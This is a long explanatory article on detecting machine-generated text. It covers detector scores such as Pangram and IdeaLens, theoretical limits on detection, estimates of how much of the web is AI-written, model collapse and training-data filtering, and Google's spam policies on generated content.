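Rajendhran and colleagues, who recount this dispute, built IdeaLens to look for machine-generated ideas instead. A language model first reduces a document to an outline whose items each have a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of their content. The researchers outlined about a million web pages, paraphrased the outlines to remove the original wording, and trained IdeaLens to predict from each outline whether Pangram had labelled the page as human or AI. They assume that on most of these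 pages, the ideas and the words came from the same source.

In one test, GPT-5.6 models wrote documents from increasingly detailed plans taken from human texts. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the model had only a topic and 7% when it had a full human outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents based on full outlines, which is correct about the wording, since the model wrote it.

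For the opposite case, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of machine-generated stories they had not read. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. Both tests suit IdeaLens unusually well, because the writers worked from the same kind of outline that the detector uses. It would be much harder to detect someone who borrows one idea from a chatbot and develops it freely.

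IdeaLens can also recognise only ideas that are typical of a model. It tends to give high scores to claims that go beyond their evidence and to numbers without context, and low scores to specific sources and discussion of drawbacks. A person can write vaguely too. IdeaLens rated Druckenmiller's ideas as 98% likely to be AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this is not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece.

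### What "96% AI" means

The newspaper 科技日报 reports that *Nature* tested an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario said that the ideas and first draft were entirely her own, that she had used AI only to polish the text, and that people had edited it afterwards. An older version of Pangram scored the article as 100% AI-generated, and Pangram 4 scored it as 96%.

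The 96%, like the 78% for *Shy Girl*, is a share of the text, not a probability or a measure of how much of the work a model did. Pangram divides a text into segments, classifies each one and calculates an overall percentage. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS explained the calculation in June 2026, when it checked submissions with an earlier version of Pangram. A segment was flagged if Pangram gave it a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text, and the score was the percentage of segments flagged. A paper with 24 of its 25 segments flagged would score 96%, whether a model had written those segments from scratch or reworded a few sentences in each. Of the 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%, which NeurIPS took as a sign of substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not proof that a model had written all of it.

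Vicario's score could therefore be a reasonable description of the wording and still be badly misleading about who wrote the article.

### Where Wikipedia drew the line

The English-language Wikipedia bases its rules on how people use a model, not on the percentage of text it generated. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist. An editor can check for these signs without a detector.

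In March 2026 Wikipedia went further and banned machine-generated article text, with exceptions for copyediting and translation. This rule is harder to enforce from the text alone, because a permitted translation can be entirely in a model's wording, and a generated paragraph that breaks the rule may show few traces of the model after careful revision.

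## Mathematical limits on detection

If a model produced the same texts as people, with the same probabilities, no program could tell its texts from theirs by the wording alone. In spring 2023, two groups of researchers, mostly at the University of Maryland, published theorems about models that come close to this. One theorem limits how well any detector can do on a single text. The other shows that enough independent texts from the same source can overcome the limit. The dispute is mainly over how well the theorems' assumptions describe real writing.

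### Total variation distance

Imagine a list of every possible text x, with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a model would. The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both sources.

Suppose only three texts are possible. People write them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which is 0.3. A detector that flags only the third text catches 50% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The gap between those rates is also 0.3, and no other detection rule can make it larger.

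*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that if half the texts are machine-generated, no detector can have an average error rate below ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. When TV is 0.3, this minimum is 35%. Even a detector that knows all the probabilities and always picks the likelier source is wrong whenever the less likely one wrote the text.

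### The limit for a single text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses AUROC's definition as the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The share caught cannot exceed 1 or the false-positive rate plus TV, whichever is smaller. So the curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the unit square. Two of the triangle's sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that area from 1 gives the formula.

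| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

When the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.5, a detector can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, and even the best possible detector would miss at least 49% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Catching more than 90% at that rate requires a TV distance above 0.89.

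The best detector often falls short of the bound. In the three-text example, the bound is 0.755 but the best achievable AUROC is 0.695. But Sadasivan and colleagues constructed a case where a detector reaches the bound, so no tighter bound based on TV alone can hold for every pair of sources.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed the green-list watermark, objected that computers choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which are all determined by a starting value called a seed. A model can therefore produce only as many different answers to a prompt as there are seeds, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1 and the bound allows nearly perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector would have to work out the seed to use this difference, which no detector could do in a practical amount of time. They prove that the bound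 changes only negligibly for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

### More text from the same source

The second theorem comes from Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Their main example is a social media account, where a detector can examine many posts and the only question is whether a person or a bot wrote all of them. If TV for a single post is above zero, however small, TV for a collection of independent posts approaches 1 as the collection grows. To reach an AUROC of A, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

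(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

so halving the distance quadruples the number of samples.

A simple counting method achieves this rate. Some set of texts is more common in the machine's output than in human writing by exactly TV. The detector counts how many samples belong to that set and puts its threshold halfway between the two expected counts. With n independent samples, the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction is at most

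exp(−n × TV²/2)

which is the kind of error bound that *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses for longer texts. At a TV of 0.5, 37 samples are enough to bring both error rates below 1%. At 0.1, it takes about 920.

Those numbers are a worst case. Suppose a model writes exactly like people except that one post in ten contains a phrase no person would use. The total variation distance is again 0.1, but a detector that looks for the phrase never flags a human and catches 99% of bots given 44 posts from each.

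In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the second passage would have raised it to only about 0.81, so other differences between the two tests may have contributed. Existing detectors also did better on longer texts, improving from around 50% to 90%. Paraphrasing lowered their performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to classify.

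Schnell points out that the two theorems are consistent. The same bound applies to a single post and to a collection of posts, but the total variation distance is larger for the collection.

### When samples are not independent

Sadasivan and colleagues object that, for a student's essay, the only additional samples are more sentences from the same essay, and those depend on each other. They add that a teacher can't realistically ask for several essays per assignment.

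Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent sentences. It divides a text into groups, such as topics, that are independent of each other. If group j has c_j sentences and the dependence within it has strength ρ_j, between 0 and 1, the required number of sentences gains a term proportional to

(1/TV) × Σ (c_j − 1) × ρ_j

and another that combines this with the original requirement. With no dependence, both extra terms vanish.

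The result is less reassuring if the dependence extends across the whole text. Suppose that the detector's scores for any two sentences by the same author have a correlation of 0.1, because they share the author's habits. By a standard formula, n sentences then provide as much information as n/(1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) independent ones. A hundred sentences are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the equivalent never exceeds ten, however long the text is. More text therefore reduces the error rate, but never to zero.

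*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) studies a more favourable case, a model of text in which the influence of the starting point fades exponentially, so passages far apart are almost independent. Real texts probably mix dependence that fades with dependence that lasts, since a topic may fade after a page while the author's habits continue to the end.

Even a fully machine-generated text contains sentences that a person could easily have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found a small share of exactly matching sentences in human and machine texts across four datasets. They then worked out what such sentences do to the second theorem. If a share α of the machine's sentences is indistinguishable from human ones, the main term becomes

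1/((1 − α)² × TV²)

where TV now measures only the remaining sentences. With α at 0.5, a detector needs four times as many sentences. This is less of a new obstacle than it may seem. Mixing in a share α of human-like sentences reduces the distance per sentence to (1 − α) × TV, and putting that smaller distance into the original theorem gives the same term. The analysis does suggest a remedy, which is to ignore the sentences that look most human and judge the rest. Wu and colleagues report that this improved existing detectors.

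### Must better models become undetectable?

The first theorem implies that detection gets harder over time only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer some evidence for it. In a toy language with three-token texts, larger networks came closer to the true probabilities. They also compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models got larger. But grouping tokens hides differences, so the real distance is probably much larger than these estimates and may not fall in the same way.

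*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection can work only until models come close enough to human writing, which it describes as the goal of their training. In its first stage, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the extra surprise that results from predicting human text with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. A standard inequality links this to TV:

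TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence goes to zero, so does the total variation distance (TV), but KL adds up over the tokens of a text. In a 500-token text, an average KL of 0.0001 per token keeps TV below about 0.16. An average of 0.01 gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. A model can therefore predict each word very well and still produce pages that are easy to recognise as generated.

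Chatbots also go through later training that rewards helpful, polished answers instead of imitation. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this stage. Both versions continued the same human-written openings, at similar lengths, in five kinds of writing. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the tuned models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively. The tuned models' wording also overlapped less with a large collection of human text.

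In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two other model pairs. They do not settle whether this kind of training must leave recognisable traces or better methods could avoid them.

Different models leave different traces in their text. A classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) could identify which model had written a text almost as well after the words were shuffled, so vocabulary must account for much of the difference. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated reviews written by particular people, but each model's reviews still formed their own cluster.

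Companies train their detectors mainly on chatbot output, so a detector's failure on base-model text doesn't prove that base models write like people. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* included base-model text in the training data, and its detector classified 97.33% of such text correctly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a formula that relates accuracy to the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. If half the test texts are human, a detector with accuracy a shows that TV is at least 2a − 1, which is about 0.95 here. The test set was small and the figure applies only to that collection, but it is far from zero.

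The same reasoning applies to the newest chatbots. In the tests by Desai and colleagues described earlier, Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of machine-generated texts with almost no false positives, so TV on those documents must have been about 0.97 or more. Although models have improved greatly since GPT-2, their ordinary output is still very far from human writing by this measure.

Someone can also train a model specifically to write like people. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested this on social media posts, using detectors trained on the same data they had to classify. The detectors classified GPT-4o's default posts with 99.9% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on human posts. So TV can shrink a great deal when a model is trained to imitate people, at least for short texts.

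### Whose writing counts as human

The theorems apply to any two sources, so "human" can mean people in general or a single author, and the choice can change how detectable a model's text is. Suppose half of all people always write "but", the other half always write "however", and a model uses each word half the time. For a single use of the word, the total variation distance is 0 between the model and people in general, but 0.5 between the model and any one person. Someone who knows the supposed author's habits therefore has evidence that a general detector lacks.

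Real models may behave somewhat like an average writer. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* cites a study of untuned models in which human writers differed more from each other than from any model.

Some individuals may also write much more like a model than most people do. Garland shows what this means for a detector that doesn't know the author. If a share s of students write within distance d of the model, a detector that catches a share c of machine texts has an average false-positive rate of at least

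s × (c − d)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the model, and a detector that catches 80% of machine texts also flags at least 7.5% of honest essays. If no student may face a false-positive rate above 1%, and even one student is within 0.05 of the model, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts.

Garland stresses that these numbers are illustrative, but considers them plausible because detectors in 2023 flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays. Results from the best current detectors imply a much smaller share. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, then by the formula, at most about one writer in 9,000 can be within 0.05 of the model. This limit applies only to writers like those in the tests. More generally, Schnell points out that good separation between one group of people and one model is little evidence about untested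 groups and models.

### What a paraphraser changes

A paraphraser replaces the machine's distribution of text with its own, so the theorem applies to the distance between the paraphrased text and human text. Paraphrasing makes detection harder if it brings the text closer to human writing, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will.

Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased machine text and found that the AUROC of zero-shot detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. Random guessing gives 0.5, so reversing every score would raise the AUROC to 0.748. By their own bound, an AUROC that high requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.29 between the paraphrased text and human writing. The paraphrased text was therefore still distinguishable from human writing, which helps explain why newer detectors can cope with paraphrasers that defeated older ones.

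### What the theorems rule out

A detector that works only from the wording cannot guarantee a correct verdict on a single short text if the writer is determined to evade it. The writer can use a model or rewriting tool that closely imitates human style, and a short text offers little evidence to distinguish the two. Even when nobody is trying to evade detection, certainty is impossible because, as Schnell explains, a text could be machine-generated with a probability of exactly 1 only if no person could have written it.

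The theorems allow very high accuracy on ordinary chatbot output, where the measured distance from human text is large. They also imply that detectors can be more accurate when they judge many pages from one source together, as some studies of websites do.

A teacher who has only one essay can get more evidence by talking to the student. Schnell compares this to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions an unseen person or machine and can choose each question based on the last answer.

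## How much of the web is machine-written, and filtering it out of training data

In 2026 several groups used detectors to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, which doesn't require classifying every page correctly. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they measured different parts of the web. The answer matters to developers who train new models on web pages, and some of them try to filter out generated text.

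### From flagged pages to a true share

The opening example of 10,000 web pages corrected the flagged share for the detector's errors. The same correction works for any collection, because

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

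If a detector flags 12% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 80% of generated ones, the true share of generated pages is (12 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 14%. If it catches only 60%, the true share is about 19%.

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate fairly well, because web pages from before ChatGPT were almost all written by people. The detection rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a large random sample of recent web pages known to be machine-written. Researchers therefore take the rate from benchmarks, whose texts may be easier or harder to detect than those on the web.

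### About a quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026. They took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of public web pages roughly once a month. To cover both major and obscure sites, they sampled domains from six tiers of PageRank, a score that is higher for domains that many well-linked domains link to. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

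The freely available detector Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages that contained English. The researchers had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 checked 1,593 of these flagged pages and found no AI writing, so the flags were almost certainly mistakes, and a simple count of flagged pages would have been far too high in the early years.

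The correction works in four steps:

1. Flags on the 30 snapshots from before 2022 give the false-positive rates, which can differ by language, page length, PageRank tier and type of domain.
2. Benchmarks give the detection rates. Open Pangram caught about 72% of generated English texts and 36% of those in other languages.
3. A Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it to fit the data, estimates the error rates and the share of generated pages together. It lets the error rates change once, after 2021, since both human and machine writing may have changed.
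4. The researchers weight each kind of page by how common it is in the snapshot.

By this method, 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Generated text was least common on the most linked-to domains, such as WordPress.org and the European Union's site, at 11.6% of pages, and most common on the least linked-to domains, at 27.5%. The two lowest tiers, which are largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for 79% of the overall rise in generated text since December 2021. The top tier holds about 4% of pages but 30% of all PageRank, a rough measure of where someone who follows links at random would spend time. Such a reader would see less generated text than the overall figure suggests.

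The share also varied by top-level domain, from 29.5% on .com to 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The 17.0% figure is uncertain because it relies on a single detector and on benchmark texts from 2023-era models in only a few languages. Estimates from other versions of the model range from 13% to 18%.

Visokay and colleagues give a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the overall share, but this covers only the uncertainty within one version of their model. Most versions with different settings gave similar estimates, from 22.3% to 24.2%. Fixing the error rates after 2021 raised the estimate to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags can come from more generated pages or more false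 positives, and separating the two requires an assumption about how much the detector's errors have changed.

The second detector, Binoculars, was not much help. On RAID, the large benchmark described earlier, it caught about 80% of the machine texts that Open Pangram caught. In the latest web snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. This fits He and Govindan's finding that Binoculars classifies text from several 2026 models as human. Binoculars is also poor at detecting text that people and models wrote together. The 24% figure therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram.

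### Why other estimates differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram for a Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. That is less than a third of the other study's 32.8% for English pages, even though the two used the same archive and detector a month apart.

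Part of the gap comes from the threshold. According to its methodology, Pew Research Center chose a threshold that matched the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3, and at that threshold Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also didn't correct for generated pages that the detector missed. If Open Pangram catches 72% of generated text at this threshold too, the formula raises the estimate from 10% to about 13%. A stricter threshold probably catches less than 72%, which would raise the estimate further.

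The pages also differed. Only 58% of Common Crawl's captures have enough text to qualify for the October study, while Pew set no minimum length. If all the generated pages in Pew's sample were among that 58%, they would make up about 22% of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without their restrictions, Open Pangram would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but 10% is below it, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

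Pew's results make the lowest estimates from the pilot less likely. Pangram 3.3 flagged almost nothing in snapshots from before ChatGPT, yet it showed a similar rise afterwards when Pew ran it on 62,370 pages. Some other evidence doesn't depend on a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes are about twice as frequent as in 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, so these increases can't show how much of the text is generated.

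Many of the pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. When Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages with a publication date after its release, the share with signs of AI rose to 35%. Just 10% to 15% of pages have such a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also arrived at 35%, for English-language websites that were new in the first half of 2025. They used the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive, instead of Common Crawl, and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram 3, dropping pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. The match with Pew is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers pages published at any time from late 2022 to July 2026.

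The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was generated or AI-assisted, and averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 2% of Graphite's unedited, model-written test articles on average, so correcting for these errors would hardly change the result. But Graphite didn't test the detectors on AI drafts that people had revised.

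| Study | Pages covered | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | As above, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
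| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated or assisted | 50% |

The generated share of all pages can rise even while the generated share of new articles stays constant. Suppose that 10% of the pages in an archive are generated, and that every year new pages, half of them generated, replace a quarter of the archive. The generated share rises to 20% after one year and 27.5% after two, then continues toward 50%. Growth slows in this example, but the October study found that it had sped up. The generated share of other kinds of pages, such as those of small businesses, may be catching up with that of articles.

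All of these studies depend at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so they probably make the same errors. None of them counts machine-written text that people have disguised well enough to pass as human. Gaps in Common Crawl's archive have the opposite effect, making the estimates too high. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* points out that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl's crawler. Even so, all the estimates are far below a 2022 forecast, which Axios attributes to Europol, the EU's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

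### Model collapse

Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is one of the largest sources of training text for language models, so as more pages are machine-written, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that over several generations, each new model can reproduce the errors of the last one and lose rare words and facts. They called this model collapse.

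Rare material disappears because every model learns from a finite sample. Suppose one human-written sentence in 1,000 mentions a particular village. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving the village out. A model trained only on a sample that omits the village may never mention it, and then neither will any model trained on that model's output.

This assumes that each generation's text replaces everything that came before. Developers can keep their old human data and add the new text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) worked out the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If c is the error of a model trained on human data alone, the error at generation n is

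replacing the data: c × n  
accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the squared error is 10c if new data replaces the old, but 1.55c if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64c, because the nth batch is only 1/n of all the data and so adds 1/n² as much squared error as it would if it replaced the old data.

This is a good reason to doubt that models will collapse completely, since old crawls are still available, but it doesn't show that generated text is harmless. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), another theoretical paper, found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Dolezal and colleagues also found that web pages with AI text were more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053. They consider it an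 open question whether collapse would occur on a web that contains text from many different models.

A model also can't learn about later events from old data. The computer scientist Dan Klein asked in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) what will fuel models if people stop creating knowledge independently of them.

### Whether developers filter generated text

Some developers say they filter machine-generated text out of their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the developers removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes filters meant to "strictly avoid" synthetic, AI-generated or template-based data, apparently in its mathematics and science text. Neither description includes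 error rates, so it's hard to know how much generated text got through. DeepSeek's wording also suggests that its filter targets mass-produced pages, so it might well miss a single polished article written by a chatbot. Most companies disclose less, according to the essay *Dream machine* (2026).

Developers deliberately train on some machine-generated text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers had models paraphrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia, or as questions and answers, and trained on both the originals and the paraphrases. Developers choose the source text and instructions for such paraphrases, but they know neither for a generated page found in a crawl.

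A large company can afford to run a detector on a whole crawl. In the October study, Open Pangram processed about 30 pages a second and Binoculars about 11. An average snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text, which would take Open Pangram about 20 months on one machine, or six days on 100. The commercial Pangram would cost about $600 million at the list price mentioned earlier, $376 per 1,000 documents, although no buyer of that size would pay the list price.

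Developers can reduce the computing power that filtering takes by running a simple test first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this to remove text related to biological weapons. A list of keywords picked out suspicious documents, and only those went to a classifier, which used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. Generated text has no such obvious keywords, so filtering it out would probably take more computing power.

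The bigger problem with filtering may be that it discards human writing. If 24 of every 100 English pages are generated, a detector that catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages would remove about 17 generated pages and 3 human ones, leaving a set that is about 8% generated. On pages that mix English with another language, the same detector would discard more than a quarter of the human writing.

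### Filtering by origin or by quality

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested filtering training data by whether a human or a machine wrote it. They trained a detector and used its scores for importance sampling, so that documents that looked human were more likely to be selected for training. This prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved them when the data contained enough human text. A method like this can tolerate some detection errors, because a wrongly flagged page is less likely to be chosen but not necessarily excluded.

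Filters can also select for varied text, regardless of who wrote it. *No Model Required* (2026) filters by entropy rate, which it estimates from how often stretches of a text repeat earlier ones. After six generations of training, the filtered data led to a 30% larger vocabulary and 42% more distinct three-word sequences than unfiltered data. Filtering by the probabilities that a language model assigned to the text did not significantly increase diversity. These results are encouraging, but we should expect a filter that selects varied text to do well on measures of variety. They don't show that the models became more accurate or useful.

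Most developers already filter pages for quality, using a classifier that scores how useful a page looks. Such a classifier may favour machine-generated text for its style, because its own examples of good text can be machine-generated. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the developers of DCLM, a widely used open dataset, trained their classifier with model-generated instructions and answers as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) used that classifier together with another whose good examples also included synthetic text.

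*GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes an earlier GLM model, reports that many near-identical pages generated from templates received high quality scores. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) concludes that filters for surface quality can't reliably keep out defective machine output, and recommends checking whether the content is correct or where it came from.

So quality filters are a poor substitute for a detector if the aim is to remove generated text. It is less clear which is better for training a model, because a good generated page may be more useful than a bad human one. None of these studies compares quality filters with detectors on a recent crawl.

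Filtering might also matter less for models trained with far more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that a model trained on raw Common Crawl text would eventually outperform models trained on filtered versions. This could take up to about 10³⁰ operations, far more than any known training run. The researchers still expect filtering to help when computing power is limited. Their data came from before 2023, when the web contained very little generated text, so the result may not hold for a crawl in which a quarter of the pages are machine-written or AI-edited.

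## Whether search engines keep generated sites out of their results

Google bans pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote them, but it doesn't ban machine-generated text in general. A generated site in the results therefore doesn't necessarily break Google's rules. Outsiders can estimate how many generated sites appear, but it is much harder for them to judge how well Google enforces its rules.

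### What Google bans

In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google (2023) published guidance saying that its ranking systems reward quality "rather than how content is produced". It gave sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts as examples of useful automated text. It added that about ten years earlier, when people worried about mass-produced human-written pages, it had improved its ranking systems instead of banning human writing. Google already treated text generated mainly to manipulate rankings as spam.

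In March 2024 Google broadened its rule on "automatically-generated content" into one on "scaled content abuse". *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) defines this as producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google made the change because it couldn't always tell whether low-quality pages came purely from automation, and the new rule applies whether or not they did.

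Google's current spam policies give several examples of scaled content abuse, including using generative AI to produce many pages "without adding value for users" and spreading pages over several sites to hide the number of pages. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Automated systems find most violations, and people review some sites.

A detector can't enforce this rule by itself, because the rule depends on purpose and value. Suppose one travel company has a model write 5,000 hotel descriptions from its inspectors' notes, and another has the same model rewrite 5,000 descriptions from other websites. The first company may well comply with the rule and the second probably doesn't, but a detector would give both sets of pages similar scores.

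According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Google tells the people who rate its search results that the use of AI tools alone doesn't determine a page's rating. Raters can give the lowest rating to generated pages that show little effort, originality or added value.

On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to state that they also cover the AI-generated answers in its search engine. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes this as a clarification. Mass-producing pages so that Google's AI will repeat their claims is now explicitly against the policies, even if the pages never rank highly as ordinary links.

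### What is public about SpamBrain

Google's main automated defence is SpamBrain, a spam-detecting AI system that Google (2022) says it launched in 2018. Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and that more than 99% of visits from its search engine were free of spam. More recently, Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* says its systems find 40 billion spammy pages a day. It says these systems use large language models, among other methods, to find patterns and connections between sites that look legitimate at first glance.

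The 40 billion covers only the spam that Google found, and the 99% depends on Google's definition of spam, which excludes generated pages that Google considers useful. None of these figures is an error rate. Google hasn't said whether SpamBrain includes a detector for machine-generated text.

Google keeps the details secret so that spammers can't use them. As an example, it says that spammers began paying each other for links after its founders published a 1999 paper on PageRank, a link-based score. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, groups the signals that SpamBrain uses into content, links, reputation and behaviour. From leaked Google data, it infers that detection works best on links, particularly on how fast a site gains them and what words they contain. It also argues that Google is "losing the war against spam", but this is opinion, not a measurement.

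From time to time Google improves its spam systems and announces a "spam update". Google's public dashboard lists four in 2026, compared with one in 2025 and three in 2024:

| Start of update | Time to roll out |
|---|---|
| 24 March | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| 24 June | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September | 13 days, 16 hours |

A longer rollout doesn't mean that more sites lost their rankings. Google has said very little about what the updates targeted. It called the March update "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). In its official notice for August, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), Google says only that the update applied to all countries and languages. The claim that the August update targeted mass-generated AI text comes from outside reports relayed in Montti's *Reports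 Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (2026).

### Why authorship is a poor basis for ranking

Search engines have practical reasons to judge pages by usefulness, links and reputation instead of authorship. One is the size of the index, which Google puts at hundreds of billions of pages and other items. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be about as good as any today. If 100 billion of the indexed items were human-written pages, such a detector would wrongly flag 10 million of them, and their owners could lose their income because of how they write.

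Wording is also easy to change. As the tests of humanizers showed, rewriting can get generated text past some detectors, and a ban on such text would give spammers a reason to try it. A generated site's other traces can be harder to hide. A search engine can check how quickly new pages appear, how many of them repeat what is already on other sites, who links to them, and whether one owner runs dozens of similar sites. These checks work in any language and don't require an up-to-date detector.

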